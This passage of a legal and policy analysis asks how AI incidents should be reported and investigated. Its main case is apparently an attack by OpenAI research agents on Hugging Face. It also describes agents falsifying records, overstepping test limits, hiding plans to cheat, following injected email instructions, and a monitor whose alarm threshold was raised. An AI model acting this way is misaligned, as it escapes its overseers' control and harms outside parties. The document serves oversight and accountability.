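The final condition is harder to meet, because the agent must use deception in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The size of the break-in may therefore not count. OpenAI could reply that the falsified commands were small tests and that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A critic could answer that agents able to falsify any record have shown a skill they would need to escape human control. Both readings are reasonable, and the act provides no test for choosing between them.

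New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same argument would arise there. If the attack met that definition, a report would have been due by 23 July in those states and by 4 August in California, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

Whether the EU AI Act covers the attack depends first on which model each agent used. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so their part in the attack probably falls outside the Act. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the exclusion does not cover because it was already on the EU market. State law does not distinguish between released and unreleased models, and the reporting forms in all three states include a question about internal use.

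The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks, so OpenAI would also have had to decide whether the intrusion caused serious harm to property or breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, for example by exposing personal data. The Code avoids this problem by setting a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI had signed the Code, and the five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 25 July.

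OpenAI's notification does not prove that the law required one. A company may report out of caution, especially after it has told the public. In July the Commission could not yet fine developers, but it would soon be able to. A case in which a developer does not report and the Commission objects would better test what Article 55 requires.

### Washington's demands and the voluntary practices

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, as Hoefer recounts. It warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts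 work with a 120-day clock*), but it named no penalty.

Companies still have reasons to comply. They may want government contracts, and they know that a hidden incident could strengthen the case for a law. But if a company and the Force disagreed about whether an event counted as an incident, there would be no statutory definition to consult and no reporting statute for the Force to enforce.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. *White House’s AI task force gets to work*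 (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period for its work that would end in mid-February 2027.

The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. In a television interview two days later, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting and that he wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. These instructions resemble safety recommendations, but no published investigation supports them and Anthropic has no formal duty to respond.

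The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October are more detailed. According to Hoefer, they advise developers to:

- keep logs that an agent cannot easily alter
- preserve evidence and reconstruct what the agents did
- analyse the root cause and write an after-action report
- strengthen the controls before the system resumes operation
- share information about control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

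In the Hugging Face case, a developer that followed the advice on resuming operation would have found out how someone had taken control of the internal service, and would have strengthened its controls, before restarting the cyber tests on 7 July. This might have prevented the attack four days later, but only if the investigation had found the agents' message board.

Michael's process and the agencies' practices cover different events. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page, and an agent reads them and deletes a customer's files, the incident would probably belong in Michael's process as a hack. The agencies would not treat it as a control incident, because an attacker directed the agent. Developers will need to know which channel to use, and ideally a single form would serve both.

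State law can give federal standards legal force. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard, but violates the state act if it makes that choice and fails to comply. The October practices are a guidance document, so they could in principle qualify if a state found them strict enough. For Illinois, they would also have to require independent audits equivalent to the state's own.

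This arrangement could weaken California's summary because the designated federal standard need not require any report to the state. Incidents reported only to the federal government might never reach the Office of Emergency Services or the Legislature. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), part of New York's General Business Law, avoids this problem by requiring developers that use the federal route to send copies to the state at the same time.

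### The White House accord

The other federal instrument is an accord on internal controls that AI companies signed in late September. It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for putting it into practice, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
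|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

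These controls address the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face. The external auditor could also be a useful witness after an incident, because it would already know the developer's systems. But the company hires the auditor, and none of the four milestones requires the auditor to investigate an incident or publish anything. The commitment on the board committee is the weakest, because the company only has to aim for a meeting and can miss the date without breaking its promise.

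### Who checks the cause and the repair?

None of the state or EU laws requires an independent investigation of an incident. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate, and the Code requires a root-cause analysis, but in both cases the developer investigates its own incident. The laws also do not require anyone independent to confirm, after each incident, that the developer has fixed the cause.

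Illinois comes closest to requiring a regular outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, and it may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

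The audit covers the developer's safety framework, which must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor could find that staff ignored the company's own rules for stopping a dangerous test. But the audit does not have to cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different section of the act. The auditor also does not have to reconstruct any particular incident, and the developer does not have to answer the auditor's recommendations.

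In Europe, the Commission could check a repair by appointing experts to test the model, and could order further measures if the repair had failed. Whether it does will depend on its staff and priorities. The final report submitted under the Code at least lists corrective actions it could test.

New York could add a follow-up stage without passing another law. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". For example, the office could require a developer to report after six months, with test results, on each change it had promised. The developer would still assess its own work, and the rule would apply only to incidents that meet the act's narrow definition.

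## Can a privately held developer be compelled to take part?

A privately held developer can be compelled to take part if a statute gives some authority power over the incident. The Chemical Safety Board investigated the 2013 explosion that killed 15 people at the West Fertilizer Company, a small private business in Texas. The NTSB has the same powers over a family-owned charter airline as over a publicly traded one, and the state reporting laws for AI apply to both private and publicly traded developers.

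No US authority has a statutory duty to investigate AI incidents and publish their causes. Current inquiries use powers that legislators created for other purposes, such as protecting consumers, and those purposes limit what investigators can demand.

### What private ownership changes

A company with publicly traded shares must tell investors about events that could affect their decisions. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, it must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company may not delay the decision unreasonably, but the US Attorney General can postpone the filing for reasons of national security or public safety.

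A privately held developer has no such duty. The law against securities fraud also covers private sales, so the developer still must not deceive the people who buy its shares, but it can keep what it tells them confidential.

Most of the large US developers are now public. Google's parent company and Meta have been for years, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, listed in June 2026. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and may complete it by early 2027, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety.

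A stock market listing may reveal less about AI incidents than one would expect. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If OpenAI had been public in July, the takeover of its internal service might have qualified. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well because the agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't have qualified.

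Even if the rule had applied, it might not have produced an earlier announcement. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Monday 20 July and told the public on Tuesday. Had it judged the incident material on Monday, its filing would have been due on Friday.

Public shareholders may also have little power to demand more. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors. Other shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they can't outvote the founders to make the company open its records.

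### What an agency can demand

An agency can subpoena a company only if a statute gives it that power, but courts then require little more. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court set three conditions: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The agency may investigate just to satisfy itself that the company is obeying the law, even without evidence of a violation.

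A company resisting a subpoena will often challenge the agency's authority to investigate, as Transocean did against the Chemical Safety Board. Even a failed challenge delays compliance, because the agency usually has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company is in contempt only if it then disobeys the court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is using this kind of power against AI developers. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both privately held at the time. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies,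 according to Curi (2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Curi's source said the FTC also planned to compel testimony from top executives and send demands to other AI organisations.

The FTC can readily ask whether a developer misled customers about its safeguards. An attack on another company during an internal test is less clearly a consumer matter, although the exposure of personal data would strengthen the connection. The FTC also uses its demands to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, so it could settle or close the case without publicly explaining why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

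Another FTC power is better suited to a review. The commission can order companies to supply information for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In 2024 it used this power to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer. Its staff published a report about a year later. The FTC could study control incidents the same way and publish its findings without a lawsuit, but it would have to choose to do so.

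State attorneys general can subpoena a private developer. California's has sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity risks, and Iowa's leads a group from 15 states seeking information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information to California, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California officials had said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so the state can investigate an incident even when the developer had no duty to report it.

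A subpoena can compel documents and testimony, but it doesn't let investigators into a building. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. Courts make an exception for a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as mining and firearms dealing, but it would be unlikely to cover AI development. If a board is meant to run tests on a developer's premises, its statute should therefore provide for warrants.

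### What Congress can demand

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena for a legislative purpose, meaning that the information could help Congress make laws or carry out its other constitutional work. Courts interpret this requirement broadly. The main limit comes from *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court denied Congress any power "to expose for the sake of exposure". An inquiry into why OpenAI restarted its tests would easily meet the requirement, because members are already drafting bills on AI testing.

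The Senate has already forced a privately held technology company to hand over records. In October 2015, one of its subcommittees subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, for records of how it screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Backpage refused, partly on free-speech grounds. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court, and in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered the company to comply. The subcommittee obtained the documents and published its findings in January 2017. An appeals court later vacated the orders because the dispute was over, so the case is a weak precedent, but it gives a rough idea of how long a company can resist.

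#### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. He sent Altman a letter with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after seeing signs of rogue activity. He also requested details of every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

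Hawley relied on the assessment by METR and Redwood to argue that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the assessment didn't establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's own report describes the alerts but includes little about the reasoning of the people who received them. A committee can subpoena internal messages and sworn testimony, which could settle the question.

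But Hawley's letter was a request, which OpenAI could legally decline. The company responded publicly that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

At a hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to share more about incidents, while Hawley focused on legal liability. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The day before the hearing, Hawley had outlined a bill in the Washington Post. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that the bill would make companies liable for recklessly designed agents and let prosecutors charge companies that knowingly fail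 to create reasonable safeguards.

The threat of prosecution might make developers more careful, but it could also make an investigation harder. A company can't withhold documents on the ground that they would incriminate it, but an individual can refuse to give incriminating testimony. If engineers feared prosecution for approving a test, the people who knew most about it would have a good reason to stay silent.

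#### What House Democrats intend to do

In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by the companies' AI agents. They asked OpenAI to answer questions and provide internal incident logs by 24 August. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI supplied only some of the logs, a week late. The Democrats were in the minority and couldn't issue a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose what to hand over.

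From January, congressional Democrats will be able to subpoena developers. They won majorities in both chambers in November, and their oversight agenda includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone. Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, so his investigation will continue only if his successor takes it up.

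On 2 December two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents. Democrats promised to begin investigations in January and said they would examine the security of companies that test models with advanced hacking abilities. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that companies must secure the systems they operate and "cannot claim that their models are simply too strong or unpredictable to control". Members are also preparing bills that would require more reporting and give government and outside experts greater access to models (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

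These promises are still broad, and it isn't clear which committee will act on them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues write that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. If the committees don't coordinate, a developer could receive overlapping demands and answer each narrowly. A new cross-party caucus also plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, but it has no subpoena power and will depend on its members' contacts.

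Republicans at the hearing preferred using existing law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit organisation, said the incidents resulted from human decisions, because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He concluded that the law could hold operators to a standard of reasonable care, and that the FTC could be more active. His list is also a good guide to what investigators should ask about. Prosecutors would find it harder to use the main federal hacking law, which requires intent to gain unauthorised access, because in many of the incidents nobody told the agent to break in.

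### Licences and contracts

A regulator has more influence over a company that needs its permission to operate. After a Boeing 737 lost a door plug in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft and stopped Boeing from expanding production of the model. US law requires no comparable licence to develop an AI model, so a regulator has no licence to suspend if a developer refuses to cooperate with a review. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the closest equivalent.

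The US government can also attach conditions to its contracts. A standard clause in many defence contracts requires the contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, give the Pentagon access for forensic analysis. A similar clause could cover control incidents. It would bind a privately held developer that had agreed to it, and it wouldn't need a new statute.

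The clause would apply only to companies that want government work, and probably only to the systems connected with that work. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a clause about products supplied to the government might not have covered them. A government that depends on a developer may also hesitate to cancel the developer's contract.

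A dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration showed another weakness of relying on government contracts. The administration moved to restrict the company's government business after Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the company's prospectus, as summarised in Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). A ruling in August largely favoured Anthropic, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. Contracts give officials influence over a developer, but officials can also use that influence in disputes unrelated to an incident. A developer might report less candidly to a customer that could use the report against it in a later dispute.

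### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but much less tolerant of laws that require opinions on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

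A requirement to report an incident's date, the systems affected and the agent's actions should be easier to defend, because that information is mostly factual. A developer would have a stronger objection to being required to publish its opinion on how far an event had increased catastrophic risk. Confidential reports to a regulator may raise fewer concerns than public ones, but sending a report to an official does not remove the problem, since the reports in *X Corp.* went to the state's attorney general.

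A duty to respond to safety recommendations could raise the same First Amendment objection, because a company that rejects a recommendation would have to explain why. The NTSB's version avoids this problem because the duty falls on the secretary of transportation, and the European and English versions are not subject to the First Amendment. A US law for AI developers would be safer from legal challenge if it only required a company to state whether it accepted the recommendation, what it had done and when it would finish. The law could also require reasons, but that requirement would be the most likely to be challenged in court.

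A subpoena for existing documents is easier to justify, because the company doesn't have to write anything new. The judge in the Backpage case rejected the company's free-speech objections.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest US precedent for an AI review board is the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with 15 members, a mix of federal officials and private experts who kept their other jobs.

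The board was created by executive order, and only Congress can grant subpoena power, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't do so. The board also didn't control its own agenda. Biden's order directed it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but officials instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

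Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was about Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of the company's digital signing keys and used it to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

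The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key. Microsoft had realised after publishing it that it had no evidence for an important part, but didn't amend it until March 2024, months later and after repeated questions from the board. This is impressive for a body that couldn't compel anyone to answer. But the hackers had read US officials' email, and the government was one of Microsoft's largest customers, so the company had a lot to lose by refusing, more than a developer with few government contracts would.

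Critics objected that people from the industry were judging their competitors and customers. The first members included employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from the Microsoft review, which addressed the conflict of interest over its findings, but Google later cited the report to market its own email and office software as safer. An AI board would have the same difficulty, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one. It would probably need full-time investigators and strict rules on shareholdings, with developers' engineers supplying facts as parties do in an NTSB investigation.

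On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had not finished its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against US telephone companies. Creating the board by executive order was quick, but it left the members without legal protection when the administration changed. A statute that gave members fixed terms and the board its own budget would make a similar dismissal harder.

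### Is voluntary cooperation enough?

Voluntary reviews can start quickly. METR and Redwood published their report four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, whereas the Senate needed ten months just to get a court order against Backpage. But the difference is partly due to the amount of work involved. The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft, which was also voluntary, took almost eight months.

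People may also speak more freely when they aren't under oath. At a New York City Council hearing in October, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta gave sworn testimony, and the council's speaker became frustrated by the lack of direct answers. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, had answered METR's questions in some depth. The comparison is imperfect because the council heard policy and research leaders in public, while METR spoke to technical staff in private, but it suggests that a witness who is subpoenaed may still not give a useful explanation.

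The strongest argument for compelling a developer to take part is that it can otherwise limit what the review covers. Carson (2026), who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the outside review happened at OpenAI's discretion, on its timeline and within limits it set. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, so more cooperation within those limits would not have brought them into the review. Only someone with the power to ask a question that OpenAI didn't want to include could have brought them in.

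Voluntary cooperation also lets companies choose which incidents are reviewed. A developer has more reason to invite reviewers when it handled an incident well than when it ignored obvious warnings, so the resulting reports would make the industry look more careful than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to give independent evaluators continuing access, which could help, but they can withdraw it. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, told an interviewer that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk.

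A board could combine the two approaches by asking first and using a subpoena if a company refuses or leaves something out. The New York hearing gives some support for this, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its speaker in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceX's AI business stayed away even after the city issued a subpoena, so an authority has to be prepared to enforce its subpoenas in court. SpaceX was a public company by then, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private.

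Evidence can be lost before a court rules on a subpoena, because a developer may routinely delete logs or reset a test environment. Carson therefore wants the law to require developers to preserve logs and records of agents' actions after an incident. This duty should begin as soon as the developer detects the incident, as it does for an airline after a crash, even if the company intends to contest everything else.

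## How can investigators use a developer's confidential information?

Investigators can use a developer's confidential information if the law lets them read it without publishing all of it. The NTSB has long handled manufacturers' designs this way. In an AI case, investigators also need to know which records to request, and the developer needs to have kept them.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts aviation's methods for tracing human error and sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a warning. The term doesn't imply that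 agents think as people do. One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each group suggests different repairs.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, material the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and their times | Whether someone told the agent to act, whether an attacker's text misled it, and where its plan went wrong | Users' messages and personal data; reasoning that a competitor could copy |
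| System documentation and access: training methods, records of changes, surrounding code, the model itself | Whether a recent change caused the behaviour, and whether it happens again under the same conditions | Trade secrets; details of safeguards that an attacker could evade |
| Tool information: versions, permissions, logins, errors | What the agent was able to do, and whether a tool failed | Passwords, account data and weaknesses in other companies' systems |

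An agent consists of a model and scaffolding, the code that passes instructions to the model and runs its tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log each component separately. Otherwise an investigator might blame the model for not responding to an error message that the scaffolding never passed on.

The agent's written reasoning is often the most revealing part of the logs, because the agent may write down a plan to cheat before carrying it out. But the reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite research finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore need to compare the reasoning with the agent's actions.

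Records of changes to a model matter to investigators because even the developer may not know what went wrong. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. An investigator with only the finished model would have had little chance of working that out.

Information about an agent's tools helps investigators establish whose controls failed. If an agent entered an account, the user or the developer may have supplied the login, or the agent may have created the account. A log of the agent's last session may not show which of these happened, because somebody could have granted access weeks earlier.

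Ezell and colleagues use a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show what outsiders can't learn from public information. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices describe the problem but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Without the logs and the record of the fix, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft addressed the right cause.

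Investigators can answer some questions only by running the agent again with the same model version, settings and environment. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators do this on the developers' premises or through a special interface that gives access to the model's internal workings. Either arrangement would let investigators experiment on a model without taking a copy.

Under the proposal, the developer's initial report to the authorities would give the exact model version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete records and share them only if the incident merited a closer look.

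### Why the evidence disappears

Developers delete logs to save storage and protect users' privacy. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default.

These periods are short compared with the time it can take to discover an incident. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days. The tip came from a test, and the company evidently still had the records. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, a 30-day rule could have erased the logs six weeks before anyone looked for them.

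The model itself may also be gone. Repairing a dangerous fault quickly is desirable, but it destroys the best evidence of the fault unless the developer keeps a copy of the old version.

#### Legal privilege

Lawyers can keep investigators from seeing a company's analysis of an incident even when the logs survive. US law recognizes attorney–client privilege and also protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have outside lawyers direct the technical experts after a security breach, and OpenAI's investigation had a similar structure.

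Courts don't always let a company withhold an investigator's report because its lawyers commissioned it. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired Mandiant, a security firm that already had a contract with the bank for similar work. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. A few years earlier, the retailer Target had run separate investigations for its business and its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

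Such rulings give lawyers a reason to discourage experts from writing things down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers often steer forensic firms away from recording recommendations, and sometimes from writing a report at all. A review board that arrived months later might find plenty of logs but no written analysis of the cause.

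Attorney-client privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An investigator can still demand the logs and ask an engineer why a test continued, even if the engineer has already told the company's lawyer.

Voluntary disclosure is riskier for the company. If it gives a privileged analysis to a government body, most federal courts will treat the privilege as waived against everyone else, including people suing the company. Congress can remove this deterrent by statute, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack with the federal government. A law creating an AI review board could include a similar clause.

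### Duties to preserve data

Under US law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, and a company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence. But neither rule stops a company from routinely deleting records before anyone suspects an incident.

The EU's AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires them to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is close to aviation's ban on moving wreckage, but it won't help much until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

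Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. Developers would keep logs longer from the start for agents in riskier settings, such as those that can spend a user's money or read material about weapons. GovAI recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve, and calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. Tracing matters for preservation because a victim has to know whose records to ask for. Hugging Face cut off its attackers on 13 July but learned only a week later that the attackers were OpenAI's.

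A workable duty would probably combine a minimum retention period for all agents' logs with the freeze Carson wants after an incident. A six-month minimum would comfortably cover the delay over the false tip. A credible complaint from outside should be enough to start the freeze, which should also cover the model version and the test environment, because investigators can't repeat the incident from logs alone.

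Keeping records for longer can reduce users' privacy, as a copyright case against OpenAI showed. In May 2025 a court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, and its obligation to keep preserving new conversations ended in September. The court later ordered it to give the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A freeze on deletion after an AI incident could be much narrower, since investigators usually need the records of particular agents.

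### How the law protects secrets

The NTSB's rules start from openness. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, anyone can request the board's records, but trade secrets have special protection. The board may disclose them only:

- to another federal agency for official use
- to a congressional committee that has jurisdiction and asks for them
- in court, under an order that keeps them confidential
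- to the public, to protect health and safety.

Before a public disclosure, the board must let the company comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. The company cannot block the disclosure. OpenAI had much more control over what METR and Redwood could publish. The law also deters leaks by federal employees, who can go to prison for up to a year for disclosing a trade secret without authority.

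Under the same section, the NTSB may not release a cockpit sound recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. An AI board could likewise keep the complete logs of an agent's reasoning sealed and publish the passages that support its findings.

A US law for AI incidents should tell developers in advance what the board may publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the law made clear that the government could disclose it.

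Public-records laws protect reports from requests by people such as journalists or competitors. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an agency must still release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. SB 53's exemption for incident reports is broader because it covers even the parts that would be harmless to release. SB 53 also exempts reports from developers' employees and developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally.

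SB 53 sets stricter rules for documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. If incident reports followed the same rules, readers would at least know what kind of information was missing, and an investigator could later check the unredacted information.

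In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate, but deletion could make it difficult to reopen a case if a later incident suggests that the original explanation was wrong. Legislators could avoid this by defining a period during which authorities are considered to still need the data in case they reopen the investigation.

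Publishers can also protect secrets by making data less precise. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a partly public database of AI incidents in financial markets. Only regulators would submit entries, which would give percentages instead of trading volumes and omit all dates. The paper tests the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents, so it doesn't show whether competitors could recognise a real one. Omitting dates would be a serious loss in a database of AI incidents generally, because nobody could use it to measure how long a developer took to discover or report an incident.

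### One finding in three versions

Suppose a developer tests a purchasing agent that is supposed to place orders only in a simulated shop, but it places 14 real orders. A review board investigates and writes two reports, one restricted and one public. A state office later mentions the case in an anonymised annual summary.

| Version | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|
| Restricted report | On 6 March the operations director raised the monitor's alarm threshold from 60 to 85 to reduce false alarms. A test on 2 March had shown that the new setting would miss 7 of 20 unauthorised orders. The first real order scored 71 and raised no alarm. |
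| Public report | The developer made its monitor less sensitive shortly before the incident, and the monitor did not raise an alarm at the first real order. |
| Annual summary | One developer reported unauthorised purchases by an agent under test. |

A legislature that received only the annual summary would not know that the monitor had failed. It would learn of the failure from the public report, but not the most important fact, that the director had the test results and raised the threshold anyway. Legislators might then fund research into better monitors when they actually needed a rule about who can weaken a safeguard.

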